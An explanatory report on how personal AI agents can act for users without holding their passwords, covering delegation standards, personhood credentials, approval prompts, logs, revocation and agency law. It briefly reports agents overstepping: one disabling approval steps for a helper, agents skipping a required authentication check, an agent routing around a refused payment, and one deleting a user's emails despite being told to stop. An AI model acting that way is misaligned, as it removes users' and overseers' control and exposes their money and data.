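The basic parts of delegation are already in common use. OAuth permissions for calendars and mailboxes have existed for years, and FusionAuth, which sells login software, now includes token exchange for agents that act for users. Companies can also limit what their own staff's agents can do. According to South, current methods work well when one organization controls the agent, the accounts and the login server, but poorly across organizations.

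Ines is in the harder position. Personal Agent Protocol, the website of a new open standard nicknamed Poppy, says most consumer sites today either block an agent or let it sign in as the user, with full access. Poppy is meant to offer something in between. A hotel might let any agent search for rooms, let an agent see reservations once its user has signed in, and let that agent book a room with the user's approval. The user signs in on the company's own page, so the agent doesn't need her password.

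Meta and Sierra, which makes customer-service agents, announced Poppy on October 6, 2026. *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents* (Dina, 2026) lists Shopify, Stripe and Walmart among Poppy's backers, but notes that Shopify and Stripe have also joined a rival protocol run by Visa. A company may support several standards or wait to see which one wins.

Poppy also doesn't yet support much of what Ines wants. The independent tracker *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (poppy.md, 2026) found that the first draft let users choose only between read-only and write access and left finer limits for later. If the airline offered only that choice, the $600 limit would again be just an instruction to the agent, and the airline wouldn't enforce it.

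Version 1.0 followed in November. Sierra says that every Shopify store now publishes a Poppy file automatically and that Muse looks for one first on each site it visits, according to *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026), a post on a Korean developer forum. But when the post's author checked three Shopify stores and the financial company Mercury on November 17, all four still had version 0.4 files, which an agent built only for version 1.0 can't use. Signed approvals and payments tied to an approval were still on the roadmap.

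The FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys, may have a better chance of reaching most websites, because many of them already use its standards. On April 28, FIDO Alliance (2026) announced a working group on authentication for agents, along with work on payments. The payments work starts from Google's AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, a record of the user's approval that merchants and card issuers can check independently. The agent group's chairs come from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, and the payments group's chairs come from Visa and Mastercard (FIDO Alliance, 2026). These companies have a stake in the rules, but a standard would be of little use if they ignored it.

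According to FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*, the groups want users to be able to let an agent sign in without giving it their credentials, to authorize it by a method that resists phishing, and to set boundaries for its purchases that a merchant can verify. The specifications are still in development. In September, FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, wrote in World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open standards* (2026) that there was still no settled way to confirm who is behind an agent's transaction.

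The practical objection to delegation is therefore serious. A user who wants a flight today can't use a permission her airline doesn't offer instead of sharing her password, and waiting for the standards could take years. The objection is weaker for email, the account that matters most, because large mailbox providers do offer OAuth permissions. Ines therefore seldom has a good reason to give an agent her email password. But the usual read-only permission covers every message, including the reset links for her other accounts. She needs a permission limited to messages from airlines and hotels. Until a provider offers one, the closest substitute is to forward those messages to the agent's own address.

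If the airline doesn't offer delegation, Ines can often split the task instead. Searching for fares usually doesn't require a login, so the agent can watch prices until Thursday and send her the best flight under $600 for her to buy herself in a few minutes. She may miss a fare that appears and disappears overnight, but for one ticket, keeping her password private is worth that risk. Splitting the task is a greater burden for somebody who books travel every day or can't get through the airline's checkout alone.

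## Proving that a real person stands behind an agent

The airline already knows Ines, so a token that names her and her agent is enough. Many website operators don't know their users' names and don't want to. The operator of a secondhand marketplace or discussion forum may only need to know that a thousand accounts belong to roughly a thousand people. CAPTCHAs no longer show that, because programs can solve them. The best-known proposal for replacing them is the personhood credential, a digital proof that its holder is a real person, which doesn't reveal who that person is.

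*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) sets two requirements for such credentials. The issuer must give each person at most one, and the holder must appear under a different pseudonym at every service, so that nobody can connect her activity across services even if the services and the issuer pool their records. The issuer could be a government, a nonprofit or a company. To avoid giving someone a second credential, it can check an identity document, scan a part of the body such as the iris, or ask people it already trusts to vouch for newcomers. The government of British Columbia already issues a similar credential.

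Each issuer gives a person only one credential, but a person can hold credentials from several issuers. If a website accepts three issuers, one person may be able to open three accounts there. Adler and colleagues accept this because a single issuer for everybody would have too much power, and three fake accounts do far less damage than 3,000.

The scheme relies on AI's inability, as of 2024, to appear in person or break modern cryptography. An issuer should therefore be able to replace its cryptographic algorithms if someone finds a weakness in them.

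### One account per person, without a name

One of the paper's scenarios involves TradeHub, an invented marketplace whose users stay anonymous. If Ines wanted to sell her bicycle there, the credential could work like this:

1. **Enrollment.** Ines takes her identity card to a state office, and her phone generates a pair of keys. The office checks that nobody has used this card for a credential before, notes the card number and adds her public key to a list. It doesn't record which key goes with which card. The private key stays on her phone.
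2. **First use.** Ines opens a TradeHub account. Her phone proves that it has the private key to some public key on the list. It also sends a nullifier, a number that it computes with a one-way function from her private key and the site's name. TradeHub has never received this number before, so it stores the number and opens the account.
3. **Second attempt.** Ines tries to open another account. The same key and the same name produce the same nullifier, and TradeHub refuses. She can't make up a different number, because the proof also has to show that the nullifier comes from her private key.
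4. **Another site.** At a discussion forum, the different name produces an unrelated nullifier. If the forum and TradeHub compare their records, they find nothing in common.

In step 2, Ines has to prove that one key on the list is hers without revealing which one. One method, used in some ring signatures, lets her fake every answer except one. Suppose the list has three keys and hers is in the middle. Her phone sends an opening message for each key, and TradeHub replies with a random number, say 20. The phone must then split 20 into three parts, one for each key, and give a correct answer for each part.

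Anyone can prepare a correct answer for somebody else's key if they choose its part before sending the opening message. Ines's phone chose 4 for the top key and 9 for the bottom one. That leaves 7 for the middle key, which the phone couldn't have predicted, so it needs her private key to answer. TradeHub receives 4, 7 and 9 with three correct answers and can't tell which part the phone worked out last. A program without any of the private keys would have had to choose all three parts in advance, and they would almost never add up to 20. (Real systems use enormous numbers that wrap around, as in the example of the split key.)

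This is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces TradeHub that a statement is true without revealing anything else. With only three keys on the list, TradeHub could still guess hers a third of the time, so Ines needs a long list to be anonymous. The credential also doesn't stop websites from recognizing her browser or writing style.

### What an agent can truthfully claim

People often run three claims together when they talk about proving that someone is human:

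| Claim | What would support it | Can an agent truthfully make it? |
|---|---|---|
| "A person is here" | A check that only somebody present can pass, such as a fingerprint on a device the agent can't operate | No |
| "A person sent me" | A permission for the agent that its user derived from a personhood credential | Yes, if a person did |
| "This named person sent me" | A permission for the agent that identifies its user, such as the signed delegation that South and colleagues propose | Yes, if that person did |

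Like a passkey, a personhood credential shows that something made the private key sign. It also shows that the issuer once gave the key's owner a credential, but on its own it doesn't prove that a person is present. Adler and colleagues give the example of a dating app that forbids its verified users to let an AI chat for them. A user can verify an account in person and hand it to an agent a minute later. The app can then only look for signs of an agent, such as activity at all hours.

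The proof a service should ask for depends on its purpose. A marketplace usually needs to know only that a person sent the agent. A hospital releasing test results needs to know whose agent it is, and a bank that wants someone to look at a €5,000 transfer needs evidence that a person is present. None of these three claims establishes what the person wanted. In the Toronto keyboard sale, Muse could truthfully have said that a person had sent it, and the buyer would still have waited outside for nothing.

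### An assistant on an anonymous marketplace

In the TradeHub scenario, AI assistants post listings, negotiate and arrange meetings for their users. The site notices a new kind of fraud, in which agents openly say they are AI but claim to act for users who may not exist. TradeHub responds by letting agents prove that a real person stands behind them.

Adler and colleagues do not specify the technical form. In one possible design, Ines's agent generates its own key pair. Her phone then makes a zero-knowledge proof that covers her TradeHub nullifier and a statement that the agent with this public key may sell a bicycle for her until Friday. The agent shows the proof and signs TradeHub's challenge with its own key. TradeHub learns that some person on the issuer's list authorized this agent, but not who.

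If Ines sends a second agent to sell a sofa, its proof contains the same nullifier, so TradeHub knows that both agents work for one person. This prevents a trick that Adler and colleagues describe. A buyer who wants the bicycle cheaply could have four agents offer $40 to $60, so that a fifth agent's $90 looks generous. But TradeHub could label all five offers as coming from the same buyer.

TradeHub can also use the nullifier to suspend Ines. If one of her agents cheats a buyer and she does nothing about it, TradeHub can block her nullifier for some months. She can't get around the block with a new agent or email address, though she could with a credential from another issuer that TradeHub accepts. The penalty is crude because it also affects her honest sofa agent, and it falls on Ines even if hostile text or a fault in the model caused the harm. It also doesn't get the buyer's money back,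 because a buyer can't sue someone nobody can identify.

### If the agent holds the credential itself

It would be simpler for Ines to copy her personhood key to the agent, but the agent could then use it at any site that accepts the credential, not just to sell a bicycle. At sites where the credential means that a person is present, the agent's login would be false.

A hijacked agent could also open accounts at sites Ines has never visited. Each site allows her only one account, so she might find years later that a dating service already has an account in her name or has suspended her for fraud.

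The loss of privacy would be worse. TradeHub can't connect Ines's marketplace account with her forum account, but anyone with her private key can compute her nullifier for every site. If a site's records leaked, a thief with her key could use the nullifier to find her account there.

She would also find it hard to shut the agent out. She could cancel a delegated permission and keep her credential, but if the agent has a copy of her key, she has to go back to the issuer. If the issuer protected her privacy by not recording which credential is hers, it may not know which one to cancel, and if it gives her a new one anyway, two are in use. Adler and colleagues discuss this trade-off between privacy and recovery and suggest backup codes, among other partial remedies. It is much better to keep the personhood key on the phone and give the agent only a permission limited to a particular site and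 task, with an end date.

### Lending, renting and theft

A delegation protects Ines from her agent, but people can still sell delegations to bots that want to use TradeHub. A bot operator could offer Sam $20 to declare that one of the operator's agents belongs to Sam, and he could do so without giving away any secret. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to emerge if credentials have no limits on use. People in these farms would verify accounts and hand them to bots, much as some people already solve CAPTCHAs for a fraction of a cent.

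The limits make this business much more expensive. Sam has one credential from each issuer, so he can sell his place at TradeHub only a few times. If the operator's agent cheats people, Sam also loses the right to send his own agents there, though that may not deter him if he never uses TradeHub.

Expiry dates limit how long a thief can use a stolen credential. If a credential lasts a year and thefts happen at random times, a stolen one works for six months on average. If it lasts 30 days, the average is 15 days. This helps only if the thief can't renew the credential, so the issuer has to check the person or the original document again at each renewal. Shorter lifetimes therefore take more time from honest holders, especially those who find it hard to get to an office.

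Secure hardware could make renting credentials more attractive. A bot operator who rents Sam's credential normally has to worry that Sam will keep using it. But Sam could generate the key inside a protected area of a processor and never see it. A program there could give the operator exclusive use of the key at TradeHub for a month, and neither could cheat the other. DelegaTEE, which would let Ines lend out her mailbox under strict rules, shows that this is practical. An ordinary proof wouldn't reveal the rental, because the hardware answers every challenge correctly.

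In *Complete Knowledge* (2023), Mahimna Kelkar and colleagues call such a key "encumbered" and propose two ways for a user to prove that their key is not. In the first, a trusted processor certifies that it has given the user the key. In the second, the user must complete a huge number of calculations with the key within a short time. Only chips made for Bitcoin mining are fast enough, and because these have no protected area, whoever operates them could have read the key. An issuer could require such a proof at enrollment. Sam could still sell a copy of his key, but the buyer could never be sure that Sam hadn't kept one.

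This is weaker than a proof of sole control because it shows that Sam has the key, not that nobody else does. It also doesn't stop him from approving each of the operator's requests by hand for a fee. Requiring the proof would make credentials harder to rent, but it would also make them easier to steal, because a phone protects a key best when its chip never releases it, and a key like that would fail the test.

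### One person, 1,000 agents

The most developed system of this kind for agents comes from World, formerly Worldcoin, which checks people's irises with a device called the Orb. In March 2026 it launched AgentKit, a toolkit for linking agents to verified people. World had verified nearly 18 million people by then, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*. Unchained's *World expands AgentKit* reports that the company widened access in June to users of agents such as Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw.

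Browserbase's *AgentKit by Tools for Humanity* describes how a person verifies at an Orb and then registers the address of their agent's wallet in a registry called AgentBook. The wallet is a blockchain account with its own private key. When the agent requests a service, it signs a short-lived message containing the web address it is contacting, and the service looks up the wallet in the registry. This is roughly the right way for an agent to claim that a person sent it, because the agent holds only the wallet's key and never receives the person's World ID. But the registration shows only that somebody once linked the wallet to themselves, and they may have sold the key since then.

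Exa, a search service for AI agents, uses AgentKit to limit free trials. According to Exa's *What is AgentKit?*, each verified person gets 100 free requests a month for each of two kinds of request, and all of that person's agents share them. For one kind of request, somebody with 1,000 agents would get:

| Rule or trick | Free requests a month |
|---|---|
| 100 for each agent | 100,000 |
| 100 for each person | 100 |
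| 100 for each credential, with credentials from three issuers | 300 |
| 100 for each person, with 999 rented credentials as well | 100,000 |

Exa applies the second rule, so one person's thousand agents would share 100 free requests. Once the allowance runs out, the agents can keep working by paying. People can still run extra agents, but doing so doesn't get them more free requests. Unchained describes a sale of 500 hats with a similar limit of one hat per verified person, however many agents that person sent.

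The last row shows when such a limit fails. If a free request is worth one cent, a month's allowance is worth $1, and few people would rent out their credential for less than that. But if each credential lets its holder buy one concert ticket that resells at a profit of $100, an operator can pay people $50 each and keep the other $50. Per-person limits are therefore much better at protecting free trials than scarce tickets.

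### When two agents check each other

Suppose the buyer of Ines's bicycle also uses an agent. Each agent then has to find out whom it is dealing with, with no person watching. *AgentDID* (2026) describes one way to do this. The buyer's agent sends a signed bundle of credentials. Ines's agent checks the signature, that each credential's issuer is on its list of trusted issuers, and that nobody has altered the credentials. It also checks that they belong to the agent that sent them, so a thief can't use credentials copied from someone else.

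An agent can pass all these checks even after it has changed for the worse. *AgentDID* adds a check of the agent's current state, because credentials stay the same for long periods. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that decentralized identifiers, which such schemes often use, don't by themselves show that an agent has legal authority to act, or that nobody has modified it since it received its credentials. According to *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026), a verified agent identity doesn't show that a language model is taking part, because a simple script can use it too. To show that a person stands behind the agent, a check also needs something like the credentials in *AI Identity* (2026), which bind an agent to its human or corporate owner.

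The agents also have to carry out the check. *Toward Web 4.0*, a survey of AI agents and blockchains (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), reports that in an earlier study "agents occasionally agreed to skip authentication entirely", but the original study's finding is narrower.

That study is *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials*, by Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues (2025). They gave agents written instructions for authenticating each other and let the language models run the whole procedure. Each model completed 100 runs in each of two settings inside one organization and 10 runs across organizations. The paper names four models, which makes 840 runs, but gives the number of models as five. In a single run, the agents skipped half of the check. One agent failed to authenticate itself, and both agreed that a check in one direction was enough to go ahead and issue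 a credential, although their instructions forbade this.

One failure in 840 runs is about 0.1%, and the true rate could be as high as roughly 0.6%, at 95% confidence. The models, from the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, are now old. On the other hand, nobody in the experiment tried to talk an agent out of the check, as a fraudster would. Ordinary mistakes were much more common. Agents forgot data they had already received, waited forever for a next step, or misspelled a field while copying a credential, which made its signature invalid.

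Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues warn against concluding that language models can never run such procedures, because their results depend heavily on how they built the system. Still, they plan to have ordinary software pass the credentials along and to leave the model the decisions that need judgment, such as whether to share a credential at all. That is sensible, because software that requires a valid signature to continue can't be talked into accepting an incomplete check.

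### Exclusion, privacy and the power of issuers

About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to figures that Adler and colleagues cite, and refugees may struggle to get or keep a credential based on one. Iris scans don't require a document, but they do require a trip to an Orb. World has since added selfie checks, as Biometric Update's *World targets central IDV, AI agent management role with selfie biometrics* reported in April. Selfie checks are easier to access, but Adler and colleagues list them among the checks that AI can increasingly fake.

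Adler and colleagues reply that services can accept several kinds of issuer and require the credential only for extra features. This is a good answer as long as the credential remains optional, but their own argument suggests that it may not. They expect people with trustworthy agents to prove that a real person stands behind each one, and everyone will then suspect agents without such proof. That would help TradeHub catch fraudsters, but it would also cast suspicion on the agent of a refugee who can't get a credential.

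Some of the privacy objections concern biometric scanning. People can't replace their irises, and outsiders can't easily rule out a hidden flaw in a scanning device, even if its maker publishes the plans. Many civil liberties groups oppose biometric systems. The Defiant reports that regulators in Kenya, Spain, Portugal, Hong Kong and South Korea have acted against World. Adler and colleagues note that some of the earlier restrictions were later lifted.

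Good cryptography doesn't remove every danger either. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argued in 2025 that people often stay anonymous by having several accounts, and that a strict limit of one account per person prevents this. A government could also force someone to hand over their secret key and then use it to find all their accounts. Having several issuers eases the first problem but does little about the second, because the government can demand every key.

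AgentKit also seems to offer less privacy than Adler and colleagues require. An agent that uses one wallet everywhere gives every service the same address, and Browserbase presents it as an advantage that the same wallet can pay and prove a human backer. Separate wallets may not help, because Exa can use the registry to trace all of a person's wallets to one anonymous identifier. If other services get the same identifier, they could combine their records of what that person's agents do. World has worked to make the underlying ID more anonymous. ForkLog reported in April that an update introduced one-time nullifiers, but these don't hide a wallet address that the agent keeps showing.

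An issuer can also decide who counts as a person online. A hostile government could refuse credentials to dissidents, and a company could choose which services may rely on its checks. World attracts particular suspicion because its co-founder, Sam Altman, also runs OpenAI, which makes Dots. In Snow (2026), *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*, the journalist Jackie Snow writes that a company founded to protect people from bots is now "helping bots borrow a person's humanity". Altman does profit from both companies, but the remark is a little unfair to the idea of verifying that an agent has a person behind it, since a website is better off knowing this than guessing.

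Adler and colleagues, three of whom then worked at OpenAI, recommend outside audits, open-source software and a choice of issuers. That choice is probably the best protection, but it exists only where services accept more than one issuer. Browserbase's agent check accepts only people verified by an Orb.

World is trying to make its credential more useful. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reported new or expanded links with Zoom, Tinder, Shopify and others, though World has struggled to win over everyday users. In October, World launched tools for banks that include checks on AI agents, according to Singal's *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (2026). However, a bank will usually need to know which customer sent an agent, and proof that some person sent it doesn't identify the customer.

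For now, Ines would gain little from proving that a person stands behind her agent. She would get some free searches at Exa, and Browserbase would give her agent a browser that websites are less likely to block. Browserbase gives paying agents a standard browser even without the proof, so these benefits are a weak reason to have her irises scanned. If a service she depends on starts to reject agents without a human backer, she should look for a credential from an issuer she already trusts, such as her own government, and keep it on her phone.

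## Approving, monitoring and revoking an agent's access

A bank may know that an agent works for Ines without knowing whether she wants the payment it requested. She can make the agent ask her first, check its log afterwards, and revoke its access if something looks wrong. Of these, only approval comes before the agent acts, so it can prevent the harm. But people soon stop reading requests if they get too many, so she should require approval only for the actions that need it.

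### Actions that should wait for the user

An agent can search for fares or pay Ines's usual phone bill without asking her. It should wait for her approval before doing anything that is hard to undo, commits her to something, or would let somebody keep or widen their access.

| Action | Why it should wait | What Ines needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| Paying someone new | The money may be gone for good | Payee, account number, amount, and that she has never paid this account |
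| Changing a password, recovery address or forwarding rule | It can lock her out, or let somebody back in later | The old and new settings |
| Sending a message that accepts an offer, cancels a contract or gives out her address | The recipient will rely on it | Every recipient, including hidden copies, and the full text |
| Widening the agent's own permissions | It can remove the other checks | What the agent could do before and after |

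The last row is included because, in one of OpenAI's replayed tasks, GPT-6 Astra turned off the approval steps for a helper it was setting up.

As with logins from a vault, Ines should give her approval on a device that the agent can't operate. South describes a standard for this called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication. The agent asks the service for permission, the service sends the request to Ines's phone, and the agent carries on with other work until she answers. Waiting for her approval causes delays, so a spending limit set in advance is often better for small purchases.

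### Why the screen must show the transaction

Suppose a roofer emails Ines an invoice for €480, and a criminal has replaced the account number in it. Her agent asks, "Shall I pay the roofer's invoice for €480?" The agent may not have detected the change, but the money would go to the criminal. If the bank writes the request from the payment order it is about to carry out, Ines sees "€480 to Kestrel Trading, account ending 3391, first payment to this account", which gives her a chance to notice that the name isn't her roofer's.

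*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tested 15 language models as approvers. They refused 30% of harmful requests when they saw the agent's description but 98% when they saw the actual transaction, though people may behave differently. The study found no gain from using a second device instead of a trusted screen on the agent's own computer, but its simulated attacker never controlled that screen. Ines can't count on her laptop's screen being safe if her agent operates the laptop, so her phone is still the better place to approve requests.

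European law already requires something similar for online payments. Under *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, part of a 2018 regulation, the payer must be told the amount and the payee, and the authentication code must work only for that amount and payee. One code can also cover a batch of payments if it is tied to the total and the listed payees, so Ines could approve five bills at once. The web standards body W3C has developed a related method, Secure Payment Confirmation, in which the browser displays the payment details and the user's authenticator signs them.

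An approval screen that shows only the technical request doesn't help much. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31 of them, a contributing cause was an approval prompt that showed a command but not its effect on the files. Ines needs to see "delete 2,140 photos" rather than the code that would delete them.

Even an accurate approval screen may leave out what she needs to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action. If the agent asked to share a folder called "Receipts" with her accountant, the request would look harmless even if the agent had copied her medical records into the folder an hour earlier. A good screen would therefore list what is in the folder and when the agent last changed it.

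### Approval fatigue

NIST warns in its 2026 post that too many approval requests cause consent fatigue, and compares this to multi-factor authentication (MFA) bombing, an older attack in which a criminal who has somebody's password repeatedly tries to log in. Each attempt sends a prompt to the victim's phone, and eventually the victim taps "approve" without thinking. An agent that asks too often can have the same effect, because its user learns to click "allow" to keep the work moving. The log then contains approvals that nobody considered, which weakens the accountability they were supposed to provide.

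Two studies from August 2026 measured how often people approve agents' actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports on a test of its coding agent with 1,053 paid testers. One ordinary permission prompt in each session was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for.

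| Study | What people judged | Share approved |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All permission prompts in normal use | 97% |
| Anthropic | A dangerous command | 86% |
| Anthropic | A dangerous command after 50 or more prompts | About 95% |
| Yan | Overreaching actions, when every action needed approval | 40% |
| Yan | Overreaching actions, when a model approved the routine ones | 46% |
| Yan | Overreaching actions that the user's own rules sent back for approval | 67% |

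Most of the requests behind the 97% were probably harmless, so it isn't an error rate. The overreaching actions in Yan's study also include a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome. Excluding that call, participants who were asked to approve every action let through 32% of the overreaching ones. But about a third of these participants let the assistant read their private messages, and a fifth let it announce publicly that they were traveling. Nothing real was at stake in either study, so people may be more careful with their own money. They may also be less careful after six months of requests than after the 11 minutes Yan's study took on average.

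Even a very attentive user will miss some requests. Suppose Ines catches 90% of harmful requests, far more than the average participant in either study, and that her mistakes are independent of one another. The chance that she approves at least one of five is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

| Share of harmful requests she catches | Chance that she approves at least one of five |
|---|---|
| 99% | 5% |
| 90% | 41% |
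| 60%, as when Yan's participants approved everything themselves | 92% |
| 14%, as in Anthropic's test | Over 99.9% |

Harmful requests are also rare, which makes them harder to catch. If Ines gets 20 requests a day and one in 1,000 is harmful, she will see a harmful one about every 50 days, after approving roughly 999 harmless ones.

### Asking less often

An automatic check can handle most requests before they reach the user. In Anthropic's test, a model that reviewed the same commands blocked 89% of them. If such a check removed 89% of harmful requests and Ines caught 90% of the rest, the chance that at least one of five harmful requests got through would fall from 41% to about 5%. This assumes that Ines notices most of what the check misses. The paid testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the check would have let through.

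Anthropic used these numbers to argue for a product decision, and they concern dangerous computer commands. A reviewing model may detect a command that wipes a disk, but it has no information showing that Ines's roofer recently changed banks. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), which reviews five commercial agents, found that the only alternative to repeated prompts was often an automatic reviewer over which users had little or no control. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems. It makes sense for Ines to let software handle routine requests and to decide on new payees and recovery settings herself.

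She could also set rules in advance, but Yan's results show how this can fail. In one group, 35 participants each chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and later approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. These included 56 actions they had said beforehand the assistant should never take, of which they approved 24. A "never" rule for private data would have blocked all the snooping without stopping any part of the task, but only 10 participants chose it. The group that wrote rules felt about as much in control as the others, although it blocked the least. Ines should therefore choose "never" for anything she can't imagine wanting, such as a new forwarding rule, and accept that she will occasionally have to change the setting herself.

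People may also pay more attention when an agent asks them fewer, larger questions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that they read the plans, but it doesn't prove that they are better at spotting danger in them, because they may reject a plan for being a clumsy way to do the job.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents look for another route after a refusal. If Ines refuses a payment to a new account, the agent might try a gift card. Anthropic's check goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The same study warns against software that learns from past approvals, since a long run of them may reflect tiredness or deadline pressure instead of trust.

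### Logs that separate the agent from its user

Approval will miss some things, so somebody has to review what the agent did. Suppose Ines's mailbox recorded 41 logins last week. If the agent has its own identifier, the list might show 36 logins by the agent, four by Ines and one by neither, and she knows which one to investigate. If the agent uses her password, all 41 are listed as hers, which South calls a "black hole for accountability and forensics".

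Business Insider reported on a user of Instinct, an agent that people reach by text message, who received a login prompt from a phone carrier. The login came from an unexpected location, and the user couldn't tell whether the agent or an intruder was behind it. Nobody established that there had been a breach. A cloud agent may log in from a data center far from its user's home, so an unfamiliar location may no longer be a useful warning for someone who shares passwords with one.

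Ines should refuse such a prompt first and investigate afterwards. If the agent triggered the prompt, refusing causes a delay of a few minutes and the agent can try again. If an intruder triggered it, approving it could give them her phone number and every code texted to it. Asking the agent whether it was responsible is a weak check, since a hijacked agent could say yes. A log kept by the agent's maker, which the agent can't edit, is better evidence. If that log shows no visit to the carrier at that time, Ines should assume that somebody else has her password.

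Most services can send an alert about a new device, a new payee or a changed recovery address. Ines should have these alerts sent to her phone or to a mailbox the agent can't open. An agent that tidies her inbox could delete a security warning as clutter, and a hijacked agent would delete it on purpose. How soon she reports a problem can also affect who bears the loss.

### A revocation drill

Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. So Ines can't rely on the chat to stop her agent in an emergency. She should practice the following steps once before anything goes wrong, using a device the agent can't operate.

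1. **Stop the agent.** Pause it in its maker's app, or shut down the computer it runs on. Save its activity log, but don't delete the agent yet, because the log may disappear with it. If a payment is under way, call the bank now.
2. **End its sessions.** Choose "sign out everywhere", first in the mailbox and then in the other accounts it used.
3. **Revoke its tokens.** Each account has a list of connected apps. Remove the agent there, and also in the password manager.
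4. **Change exposed passwords.** Start with the mailbox, then change every password the agent knew or could have found. Replace authenticator seeds it could read.
5. **Check the ways back in.** Look for unfamiliar recovery addresses, phone numbers, passkeys, forwarding rules and mail filters. If there is one, remove it and repeat steps 2 to 4, since somebody may have used it in the meantime.
6. **Review what it sent.** Read the sent and deleted messages, check payments and bookings, and tell anyone who may have relied on a false message.

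Ines would need to log the agent out of her mailbox before changing the airline password. Otherwise, the agent could request a reset link and change the password again.

Changing the password may not end the agent's access, though many people would stop there. Open sessions and tokens work without the password. Some services cancel them when it changes, but Ines can't assume that hers do.

| What the agent or an intruder has | Changing the password | Signing out everywhere | Removing the connected app |
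|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the password | Ends its use | No effect | No effect |
| An open session | Depends on the service | Ends it | Usually no effect |
| A token | Depends on the service | Often no effect | Ends it, sometimes after a delay |
| A forwarding rule | No effect | No effect | No effect |

No step in the drill can delete data that the agent has already copied. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1675* describes how, in August 2026, an agent called Instinct summarized some emails belonging to Claire Vo, the founder of an AI product, three hours after she disconnected it from her Google account. Instinct had kept copies so that it could search them later. The newest stored email reportedly dated from before the disconnection, so the incident doesn't show that Instinct still had access to her mailbox.

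Creator Economy's *Instinct vs Grok Bot vs ChatGPT vs Hermes* quotes Instinct's privacy policy, under which disconnecting a service does not automatically delete the data collected from it. Users can delete that data on a separate page, and Ines should do so once she has saved the log. She then depends on the company to delete every copy, and the company can't delete what the agent has sent to anybody else. Changing a password makes any copies of it useless, but she has no similar remedy for a medical letter that has been copied.

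### Short expiry and active revocation

Unlike revocation, expiry ends access even if nobody notices a problem. The table compares the two by how long a thief can use a stolen token on average, assuming that the thief copies it at a random moment in its life and that a revoked token stops working at once.

| When Ines revokes it | One-hour token | 90-day token |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 30 minutes (at most an hour) | 45 days (at most 90) |
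| Three days after the theft | 30 minutes, because it has already expired | About 3 days |
| Ten minutes after the theft | About 9 minutes | About 10 minutes |

The token's lifetime hardly matters if Ines reacts within minutes, but if she never notices that it was copied, a 90-day token exposes her account for 2,160 times as long as a one-hour token. Most people don't notice a copied token within minutes, so short expiry is more dependable protection than a quick reaction. NIST also advises short-lived tokens with narrow permissions, and notes that many agents exist only briefly while their credentials remain valid.

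This advantage is weaker if a thief also copies the refresh token, because the thief can then keep obtaining new one-hour tokens until the refresh token expires or somebody revokes it. Even within a single hour, a hijacked agent making one request a second could make 3,600 requests, enough to copy most of what matters in a mailbox. If the service offers request limits, a limit of 20 would protect Ines better than the one-hour expiry.

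Revocation can be slow too. Some servers check only a token's signature and expiry date, not whether it has been revoked. When Ines removes the agent from her list of connected apps, the issuer stops renewing the token, but the current one may keep working until it expires. A one-hour token would stop working within an hour, but a 90-day token could last almost three more months, so a service that issues such long-lived tokens should check every request against a list of revoked tokens.

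If Ines had to approve every renewal herself, short expiry times would bring back approval fatigue. She would have to approve a 90-day permission about four times a year and a one-day permission 365 times. For a single errand such as the flight to Chicago, the permission can end when the errand is done. For a standing job such as sorting mail, she can grant permission for 90 days and let the software renew one-hour tokens in the background, as long as she can cancel the permission at any time.

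## Who bears the loss when an agent uses a person's credentials

Revoking an agent's access doesn't bring back money the agent has already sent. Whether the account holder recovers it depends largely on whether the law treats her as having authorized the payment, which is harder for her to deny if she gave the agent her credentials.

### Authority in agency law

Agency law covers cases where one party, the principal, authorizes another, the agent, to act on their behalf. Suppose Ines hires a human travel agent, Paul, and tells him to spend at most $600. That instruction limits his actual authority, the power she gave him. If she has told a tour operator that Paul does her bookings, without mentioning the limit, he may have apparent authority to spend more. As South and colleagues explain, a principal can be responsible for whatever a reasonable outsider would think the agent was authorized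 to do. If Paul signs for a $900 tour, Ines owes the operator $900, because the operator can't be expected to investigate her private instructions. She can then claim the extra $300 from Paul.

Ines can't claim the $300 from her AI agent, which has no money and can't be sued. Software also can't agree to owe her loyalty, as a legal agent must. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential 2006 summary of US law, therefore treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, even if it malfunctions in a way nobody foresaw. On that view, Ines has to answer for her agent's purchase roughly as if she had made it herself. She can try to recover the money from the agent's maker, but the maker's terms probably limit what it has to pay.

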